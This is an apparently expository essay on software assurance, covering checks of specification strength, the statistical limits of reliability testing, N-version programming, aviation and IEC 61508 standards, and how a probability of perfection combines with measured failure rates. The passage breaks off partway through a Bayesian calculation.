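A specification is complete in one sense if it fully determines the program's output, and in another if it captures everything people wanted. Software can often check for the first kind of completeness, but it can check for the second only if someone writes down what people wanted, which produces another specification.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, built a tool that checks whether a specification fixes the output for each valid input. They call a specification strong if it accepts exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it accepts more than one for some valid input. A specification with no valid inputs is vacuous. These definitions apply only to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input.

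To certify that a specification is strong, DafnyCert generates a small program that calls the original method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny analyses each call using only the method's specification, so if the proof succeeds, the specification alone must force the results to be equal. DafnyCert also looks for contradictory assumptions by checking whether Dafny can prove "false" at the end of this program, although Dafny may fail to find a contradiction that exists.

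A certificate that a specification is weak consists of two programs that Dafny verifies against it and an input on which they give different results. A failed proof does not show that the specification is weak. DafnyCert creates candidates for the second program by changing the original, for example by swapping two elements of a list or replacing the whole body with a default answer. It then runs the original and the variants that Dafny verifies on up to 200 generated inputs.

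One method in the test set calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification, which the benchmark that supplied the method had labelled strong, requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

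Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and the tool produced 91.3 percent of the certificates automatically. They certified 587 specifications as strong and 3,323 as weak. The proportion of weak specifications is a poor guide to ordinary verified code, because most of the methods came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a language model for both weak and strong specifications. The benchmarks' labelling errors are more informative. In the benchmark labelled by people, 19 of the 218 methods had specifications that were marked as strong but turned out to be weak. In the other benchmark, 252 of the 359 specifications marked as strong in single-method files were weak.

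A strong specification can still be wrong. Suppose an engineer mistakenly specifies the lower of the reactor's two temperature readings, a and b, by requiring the result to be at most a, at most b, and equal to one of them. This specification is strong, but a program that meets it could shut the reactor down too late. Silva and colleagues found a real case in which a specification allowed exactly one output for each input but did not match the written description of the task.

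An engineer may leave a specification weak on purpose. "Keep the level below 95", for example, permits many different controllers, and the engineer may want that freedom. A certificate of weakness shows that the specification leaves something open, but people have to decide whether it matters.

Machines can also detect other defects. *Vero* (2026) reports an audit that used proofs to find specifications that contradicted each other, that no program could satisfy, or that left out a condition on the inputs. Each of these defects can be found from the specifications and the code, without knowing what the author intended.

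### Ten faults in the specifications of verified systems

Researchers have also found weak specifications in real software. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined six formally verified open-source systems and found ten faults in their specifications, all of which the systems' developers confirmed.

A simple automatic check found five of the faults by looking for outputs that the specification leaves partly or wholly unconstrained, or inputs that it ignores. Two of these faults were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. An "encrypt" function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied the library's specification.

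IronSpec also makes small changes to a specification and checks whether the existing proof still succeeds. If it does with a stricter specification, the original was looser than the code, and the difference is worth investigating. This method exposed a fault in the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. For two operations, the specification would have accepted a program that avoided corrupting files by always returning an error.

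Three of the faults were in QBFT, a protocol for keeping a blockchain consistent even if some of the participating computers are malicious. The proof relied on a formal description of what an attacker can do, which was too restrictive because it stopped the attacker from copying signatures out of certain messages. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed an attack that broke the protocol's safety property. The attack relied on a second fault, which let the attacker attach honest participants' signatures without having received them. The two errors had cancelled each other out. The third fault was a loose specification of the function that creates new blocks.

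The six systems were not necessarily running faulty code. For the five faults found by the automatic check, the existing programs appeared to be correct. But a programmer could later introduce a serious bug into one of them, and the proof would still succeed.

In each investigation, a person finally had to decide what the developers had intended. Across all the specifications tested, 61 changes left the proofs valid, and Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of these as false alarms because the specifications were deliberately loose at those points. They conclude that nobody can prove a specification correct, since it is itself the formal statement of what its author intends.

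### A specification taken from a payment system's code

Most software has no specification. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) tried to derive a specification from the code of a working payment system. Dubray owns the restaurant that uses the system and built it with Claude models, which also wrote a formal model of it. The system has to keep a cash register, a card terminal and a payment company's servers in agreement. The register cannot communicate directly with the terminal, so it checks the payment's status on the servers every two seconds.

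The model has two parts. One describes how the register changes state, and it reproduced all 101 transitions Dubray had recorded from the running code. The other describes the surroundings, including customers, staff, lost messages and the payment company. Each action in this part has a reference to the lines of code it represents, but the part could not be compared automatically with the real surroundings. Dubray took the requirements from the code's comments and mechanisms. They include never losing a charge, never charging twice, and never charging for a cancelled payment.

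A model checker explored every reachable state and found no violation under the failures that the code was designed to handle. Dubray then added five further events one at a time, such as a database error or a badly timed cancellation, and each produced a violation. Running the code revealed two more gaps, for a total of seven. Nearly all occurred because, when the code gave up on a charge that might still go through, it did not save the record that a later clean-up routine needed to find that charge.

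The most serious gap occurs when a staff member cancels a payment while the request to create the charge is still on its way. No charge exists yet, so the register marks the payment as cancelled. The charge then appears on the terminal, and the customer taps a card and is charged, but the register does not record the payment. Dubray reproduced this and two other gaps by running the real code against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's servers. In one of those runs, the register recorded a payment of $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid.

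Another gap turned out to be less serious than it was in the model. If the register sends the same request twice, the payment company replies that it is a duplicate. In the model, if the next status check also failed, the register could decline a payment that had succeeded and keep no record of it. When Dubray sent a duplicate request to the company's own test service, the reply gave the existing payment's identifier in a different place from where the code looked for it. The code for handling duplicates therefore never ran, and the register treated the reply as a general error, which does leave a record. Dubray reclassified the gap from a lost charge to a delay, in which a successful payment can remain unconfirmed until the clean-up routine deals with it.

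The model had predicted a fault that could not occur and missed one that did. The code and the emulator came from the same project and were based on the same misunderstanding of the reply, which carried over into the model. A specification taken from code is good for exposing inconsistencies within the code, but it can also copy the programmer's mistakes about the world.

Some requirements were not in the code. An early version of the repair refunded partial payments automatically. Dubray removed this feature because the register cannot limit refunds to particular employees, so anyone on the staff could have issued them. The repaired model also rules out double charges only by assuming that staff never retry a payment on an order that is visibly paid. Dubray checked only safety properties. The model checker verified that recovery from a lost record always remains possible, but not that the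 clean-up routine eventually recovers every payment.

### What a written specification is worth

The payment study also supports the case for specifications, since writing the model exposed faults in a system that was already taking customers' payments. *Validation Obligations* (2021) describes how formalising a document on the European train control system uncovered around 40 issues in the original requirements and led to changes in the document. Railway experts could help correct the issues because the modellers presented the formal text as pictures. The tool in *Specula* found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported.

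More detailed specifications also make testing more effective. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) found that automatic tests of a software library detected twice as many real faults when much fuller specifications replaced its partial ones. These benefits don't require a finished proof or a complete list of hazards.

Another argument for specifications is that people can read them. The part of the QBFT specification that describes the attacker's possible actions is 48 lines long, while the program and its proof total 15,071 lines. Reviewers can check 48 lines carefully far more easily, and developers of verified systems often rely on such reviews.

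But two of the QBFT faults were in the description of the attacker. A short specification can be wrong because it omits something, and a reviewer may see nothing wrong with the lines that are there. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a one-line specification for a sorting program, which requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next. The line is correct, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

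Like Rushby, they recommend challenging a specification, using particular examples. For the sorting program, a tester might check whether the specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. It accepts this output, which reveals the missing condition. Tests like this find only omissions that someone thinks to look for, but they take little effort compared with the proof. Goldweber and colleagues, who were not experts on the verified file server, found the fault in its specification in one to two hours.

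## What testing and operating experience can show about failure rates

An engineer can also run the finished system, count how often it fails, and estimate the probability of failure directly from that count. A test can expose a missing requirement or a wrong assumption as well as a coding fault, provided that someone recognises the failure.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a protection system's probability of failure on demand is p, and an engineer tests it on n randomly chosen demands. The system handles each demand correctly with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the system has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. A thousand successes are therefore weak evidence that p is below 1 in 10,000.

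To claim with confidence C that the probability of failure is below p, the engineer needs so many tests that a system no better than p would pass them all with probability at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.000100005, or about 30,000 tests without a failure. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the engineer needs about 3/p tests for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 percent. The Sizewell B target of one failure in a thousand demands would take about 3,000 tests at 95 percent. An engineer who allows for one failure from the start can still support a claim of 1 in 10,000, but needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000.

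In *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?*, a talk on verification and validation, Rushby puts the practical limit of this method at a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

### When the calculation applies

The tests have to follow the operational profile. The faulty program for the largest of four numbers would pass 30,000 tests if the readings in them were always sorted. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which means knowing the right answer to every test. Testers often get the answers from a second program, and they will miss any fault that both programs share.

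The software must stay the same too. If a programmer repairs a fault during the tests, the earlier successes were those of a different program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that any change means restarting the tests, unless the engineers can justify keeping the old results. They add that the resulting reliability claim covers only the tested version on the tested hardware.

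They object mainly to the assumption that the probability of failure is the same on every run. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter, and fails when the counter returns to zero, would work 65,535 times in a row and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

These examples are more of a problem for service history than for random testing. A tester who drew 30,000 dates at random from the years of intended use would expect to draw 29 February about 20 times. The counter fault is harder to find, because a tester who restarts the program before each test will never see it. A realistic test would have to include a long period of earlier running, which would make each test take far longer. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that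 stores nothing between runs, and many protection functions are close to that.

### What a failure-free period says about the future

The 95 percent in the test formula means that a system no better than p would pass at most one time in twenty. It does not follow that a system which has passed is 95 percent likely to be better than p. To get a probability for a particular system, an assessor has to use Bayesian inference, starting with a degree of belief in each possible value of p and updating it on the test results.

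Suppose the assessor starts with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After k demands without a failure, the probability that the next m will also succeed is:

(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

When m is k + 1, this is exactly one half. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same point about hours of operation. If an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving the next thousand. It would need to have run for about a billion hours without failing for the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion.

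The starting belief here is very pessimistic, since it gives a 90 percent chance that the system fails on more than a tenth of its demands. An assessor who knows that the software is simple and came from a careful team could reasonably start with a more favourable belief. Evidence from a proof might justify some belief that the software will never fail. But the conclusion then depends largely on the starting belief, which the tests can't check in the range of failure rates that matters.

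Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that predictions from failure-free testing depend heavily on prior beliefs about p, the probability of failure on a demand. If all values of p are considered equally likely before testing, 4,602 failure-free demands give about a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will succeed, or 82 percent for the next 1,000. They then suppose that the assessor can state only the probability that p lies in each of three ranges, and they use the least favourable distribution that fits. This distribution gives weight to values of p low enough for the system to pass the tests but high enough for it to fail later. Although each range has the same probability as in the first case, supporting the same claims now takes between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands.

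A single failure further increases the number of demands required. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the total rises from 4,602 to 9,229 when all values are treated as equally likely. With the cautious method, it rises to between about 52,000 and 63,000. For some choices of the ranges, no number of later successes is enough to support the claim after one failure. Salako and Muhammad also report earlier work in which small departures from independence between demands had a large effect on the result.

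### A billion flight hours

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a calculation about a whole fleet. Rushby describes the aim as no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all the aircraft of one type. Suppose there are 100 such aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. If about a hundred different failures could each cause a catastrophe, and each happens r times an hour, the expected number of catastrophes is:

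10,000,000 × 100 × r = 1,000,000,000 × r

At one failure per billion hours, the fleet would have, on average, one catastrophe over its lifetime, so each kind of failure has to be rarer than that.

A similar formula applies to software that runs continuously. A system with a failure rate of r survives t hours with probability e^(−rt), so showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r takes about 3/r hours without a failure. For aviation's target of 10^−9 failures per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of running one copy.

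Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce one failure. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the average wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, it is still about 114 years. If the failure rate were ten times higher, at one failure in a billion hours, a single copy would take about 114,000 years to fail on average.

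Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by repairing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10^15. At the same pace of improvement, the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often as a program improves.

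Systems that act rarely can be tested in less time. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years. This is why statistical testing suits protection systems much better than flight controls. Cheap computing could shorten the longer tests too. Ten thousand simulated copies running at a hundred times normal speed would cut the expected wait for a failure to about a year. But the simulator would have to reproduce the rare circumstances of real flight at the right frequencies, and nobody has a billion hours of flight records to check it against.

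### Why several versions do not solve the problem

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. Engineers could then test each program as far as is practical and calculate a much lower failure probability for the system.

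In Butler and Finelli's example, the three programs run once a second. If they are assumed to fail independently, the calculated probability of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with each other. The program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 true-or-false or similar results for each case. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases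 and compared the results with those of a program that others had already tested extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

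About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

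Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied, and wrote that N-version programming might still help, though less than the theory predicted. When supporters of the method attacked the experiment, they answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to industry. But one clear failure of independence is enough to show that engineers can't assume it.

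In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using the original specification, and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such cases would be expected. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle.

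Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Most of the drop in the average came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, so voting gave almost no protection where two members shared the common fault. Voting helps against isolated mistakes, but engineers cannot calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

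Better-separated teams might write programs that fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show this at the level aviation needs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. Yet an engineer who tested the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

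### What the standards require instead

Since nobody can measure whether a system meets the strictest failure-rate targets before it enters service, the main standards require evidence about how the software was developed and checked. Aviation's standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into levels by how serious a failure could be, with Level A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe.

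Rushby sets out the number of objectives in the previous version, DO-178B, beside the failure rates that engineers associate with each level:

| Level | Objectives | Associated failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| C | 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 65 | 1 in 10 million |
| A | 66 | 1 in a billion |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds only one objective, but that objective demands much more thorough test coverage, and Level A also requires more independent checking. Although the associated failure-rate target becomes a hundred times stricter, nobody has derived the targets from the objectives. Rushby asks how the amount of verification relates to the degree of reliability, which the standard does not explain. DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. The target is part of the aircraft's safety analysis, which relies on the software without a measured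 probability of its failure.

An experiment could not easily show how Level A relates to a failure rate. Researchers would have to measure the failure rates of many Level A programs, and each measurement would again require about a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can settle comparisons between formal verification and multiple-version programming only for software of low or moderate reliability.

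DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs to meet some of the verification objectives, including some otherwise met by testing. Developers must justify the method and its assumptions, and they still have to test the program on its target computer. The supplement does not assign a probability to a proof.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a numerical target for the safety function and a set of recommended development and verification techniques, so it has the same unproved step from activities to numbers. Unlike DO-178C, however, it accepts statistical evidence about software. An annex sets out how much failure-free experience would support a claim for existing software. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, which at 95 percent confidence are:

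| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 3 billion |

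These figures come from applying the test formula to the stricter end of each range. The annex is guidance and is not binding. A product with 10,000 copies running continuously would collect the hours for SIL 3 in about three and a half years. But the hours count only if the product was doing the same job in similar surroundings, the software did not change, and the owners would have noticed and reported every failure. Running an operating system for 300 million hours in office equipment does not establish that it will work in a chemical plant. Fault records are often the weakest part of such a claim, because a user who restarts a frozen machine may never report the failure.

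### The case for relying on activities

Daniels and Tudor defend aviation's approach by citing its results. They count 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. They report that in that time no aircraft was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to either standard failed to implement its requirements. They also describe accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

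If all those jets had flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have flown about 2.4 billion hours. With no accidents of this kind, the formula would put their average rate below about 1.2 per billion hours at 95 percent confidence. The true total is smaller, because the fleet grew over the period and some aircraft had older software. The record therefore supports a rate of at most a few per billion hours for this kind of accident.

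The accident record gives an average over many programs, which applies to a new program only if that program resembles the old ones. Software failures may also be much more common than accidents, because pilots and backup systems can prevent a failure from destroying an aircraft. The record also doesn't show which of the 66 objectives helped most, or whether careful companies would have done as well with a different list. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that this approach "falls far short of providing the assurance needed". Daniels and Tudor reply that the later record has made the situation more satisfactory, and recommend wider use of formal methods, backed by testing. Tudor's company sells a formal verification tool, but their argument from the accident record doesn't depend on that tool.

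Software reliability is worth measuring where possible, even though no general method exists. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it everywhere, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. For a protection system that needs a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a few thousand realistic tests are a modest addition to the usual activities.

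In 2022, Daniels and Tudor reported that a joint American and European group was working on guidance for using commercial and open-source software in aircraft, including how much credit to give its service history. European and American regulators disagreed about when multiple, different versions of software were needed, and were still trying to reach agreement. Under a draft European position, a good development process was not enough by itself to protect against a common fault that disabled all the flight controls.

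## Turning evidence of proof into a probability of failure

No standard explains how extra verification lowers a failure rate, and many engineers do not think of verification that way. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) report that, in their admittedly limited experience, people who build or approve life-critical software see an additional check as raising the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. Several researchers have worked out how to calculate with this probability.

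### Perfection and correctness

In this literature, software is perfect if it will not fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs in its operating environment. A program that misspells a log entry may violate its specification and still count as perfect in this sense.

A correct program meets the specification that someone wrote, but it is still imperfect if it doesn't meet the one they should have written. Code that returns the lower of the reactor's two temperature readings, as the mistaken specification required, is correct but can shut the reactor down too late.

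A proof is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the software is perfect, because the specification may be wrong, the analysis may have a gap or a tool may be faulty. An assessor expresses the remaining doubt as a probability of imperfection, which is their degree of belief that the software is not perfect.

### From imperfection to failure

The chance that a program fails on a randomly chosen demand splits into two cases:

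P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first term is zero:

P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

The reasoning is the same as for the tank, with "the software is imperfect" in place of "an assumption fails". If a program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, and would fail on one demand in a thousand if it were, its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who knows nothing about how an imperfect version would behave can claim only 1 in 100.

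That looks like a poor result for a single demand, but the bound does not get worse as demands accumulate. If p is the probability of failure on demand of an imperfect program, the chance of surviving n independent demands is:

P(no failure in n demands) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − p)^n

The first term does not depend on n. Bertolino and Strigini use this to compare claims of perfection with claims about failure rates. They calculate the chance that three systems get through their whole working lives without a failure, if all the assessor has is a probability of failure per use:

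| System | Uses over its lifetime | 1 failure in 1,000 uses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | 0.99999994 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

For the reactor, testers can measure a failure probability that is nearly low enough. For the airliners, even a failure rate of one in 10 million flights leaves a 30 percent chance of at least one failure over the life of the fleet. A 90 percent probability that the software is perfect would guarantee at least a 90 percent chance of no failure in every row, including the cars.

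However, a 99 percent probability of perfection does not indicate how badly the software would behave if it were imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini point out that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket was delivered with a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. One realistic test would have exposed it. They conclude that assessors generally need both kinds of evidence.

### What the probability of imperfection means

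A finished program either contains a dangerous fault or does not, so a 1 percent chance of imperfection may seem odd. Rushby explains the idea with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads half the time still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and studying the coin will not reduce it. If the coin might be bent, the chance of heads is also uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, and tossing the coin many times reduces it.

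Failure on demand fits this picture well, with each test corresponding to a toss. To apply it to imperfection, Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable engineers might have written for the same problem using the same methods. The chance in the world is then the proportion of those programs that are imperfect, and the real program is one draw from them.

Nobody can draw thousands more programs from the same development process, so in practice the assessor's figure is a judgement. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes the proportion of imperfect programs in such a population from an assessor's confidence in one particular program. An assessor who has spent a year examining a program might reasonably trust it more than the average program produced by the same process.

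### A complex channel and a simple one

The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. One is software-based and has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a measured failure probability for a complex channel with a probability of imperfection for a simple one.

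Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Suppose that A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA, that B is imperfect with probability pB, and, for the moment, that the assessor knows both numbers. The system is safe whenever A works, and it is also safe whenever B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

An imperfect B might still work on this particular demand, but Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that. They assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The right-hand side equals:

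P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

Whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived, and the plant does not choose its demands accordingly. If A fails on one demand in a thousand, it does so whether or not B has a fault. The first factor is therefore just pA, which gives the theorem:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied in the same way, because both depend on the demand. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand, and multiplying gives one in a million. But if A has just failed, the demand must be hard, so B has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. The system therefore fails on one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times the multiplied figure. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand,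 so a hard demand does not make imperfection more likely.

The argument would not work if "perfect" were replaced with "has a valid proof". Channel B can have a valid proof and still fail because its specification is wrong, so the system might fail too.

### When the assessor's beliefs are linked

Assessors do not know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers understood the plant. If they did, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 100. If they did not, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 2. The averages are about 0.0011 for pA and 0.059 for pB, and their product is about 0.00006. But because the large values occur together, averaging the product over the two cases gives about 0.0005, nearly eight times as much.

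Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by estimating a separate probability, C, that the two channels share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement or a common sensor. They assume pessimistically that the system always fails if such a fault exists, and treat beliefs about the channels as independent otherwise:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB when there is no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. They think C could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million, but choose the higher value to allow for any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB. The higher value matches the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults.

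In *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an exposition of the method, Peter Ladkin argues that an assessor probably cannot reasonably treat flaws in channel A and imperfections in channel B as independent, because the same misreading of the requirements could affect both. Ladkin accepts C as the remedy and, using 1 in 1,000 for each channel, calculates a total of about 1.1 in 100,000.

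In both examples, C contributes at least half of the total. Reducing B's probability of imperfection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers Littlewood and Rushby's bound only from 2 in 100,000 to just over 1 in 100,000. A better proof of B does not help with a sensor that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that perhaps people should distrust claims of extremely high reliability, or that C may be too crude because it combines genuine shared faults with links between beliefs.

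Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid C by asking only for separate beliefs about each channel and assuming the worst about how they are linked. The resulting bound can be very conservative. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95 percent confident that pB is below 1 in 100, the bound on the system's failure probability is about 1 in 20, because the two 5 percent doubts might coincide and nothing would then rule out a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 1 in 1,000 and pB is below 1 in 10, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000.

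They also found a rule for combining confidence levels, which is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that pB is too, can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. This sounds much better than 1 in 20, but the rule doesn't limit the failure probability in the other 15 percent of cases.

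### Rushby's budget

Rushby's 2009 paper gives a numerical example of what a proof would have to establish. The complex channel has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, roughly the limit of practical testing, and the simple channel has the same probability of imperfection. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 100 million. Adding a shared-fault term, C, of 1 in 100,000 would make the total about a thousand times higher, so the example assumes that shared faults are handled separately.

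Rushby divides the simple channel's budget of 1 in 10,000 among the hazards to verification that he considers active. He assigns most of it to errors in formalisation and gaps in the analysis, and 1 in 100,000 to unsound tools. He then argues that an assessor could justify about 1 in 10,000 for errors in formalisation, after carefully challenging the formal statements, and a similar figure for the gaps, after testing. With the figure for tools, these add up to 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the budget, but he intends them only as orders of magnitude.

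The figure for formalisation is the hardest to justify. If it means that one in 10,000 comparable formalisations contains a fault that matters, an assessor would need to count about 30,000 without such a fault to support it at 95 percent confidence, and nobody has that many. Rushby relies on judgement instead and describes the figure as feasible and plausible. Littlewood and Rushby were more cautious in 2012, when they chose 1 in 100 for the whole simple channel and wrote that, because the idea was new, "there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection".

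Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification faults in six verified systems, which also suggests that 1 in 10,000 is too optimistic for ordinary verified software. But those systems are larger than the ones Rushby had in mind, and a faulty specification does not always mean an imperfect program. The existing code apparently worked despite at least half of the faults.

Claiming a 1 in 10 probability of imperfection would still be valuable, and it is far easier to defend than 1 in 10,000. Rushby (2013) points out in his slides *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* that nuclear assessors who rely only on testing are in effect setting this probability to 1. If verification let them set it to 1 in 10, they could support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by testing only to 1 in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 tests instead of 30,000, provided that their beliefs about the two quantities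 are independent.

The required figure also depends on what the simple channel does. If it is a backup, it can fail by shutting the plant down unnecessarily, and no second channel can compensate for that. For a monitor whose false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a probability of imperfection of around 1 in a million. If tests showed that false alarms would be rare even if the monitor were imperfect, this could be relaxed to about 1 in 1,000.

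### What failure-free running adds

Operating experience can strengthen a belief in perfection. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a protection system is perfect, and that otherwise it fails on one demand in a thousand. The system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. A perfect system would certainly do this, and an imperfect one would do it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. By Bayes' theorem, the new belief in perfection is:

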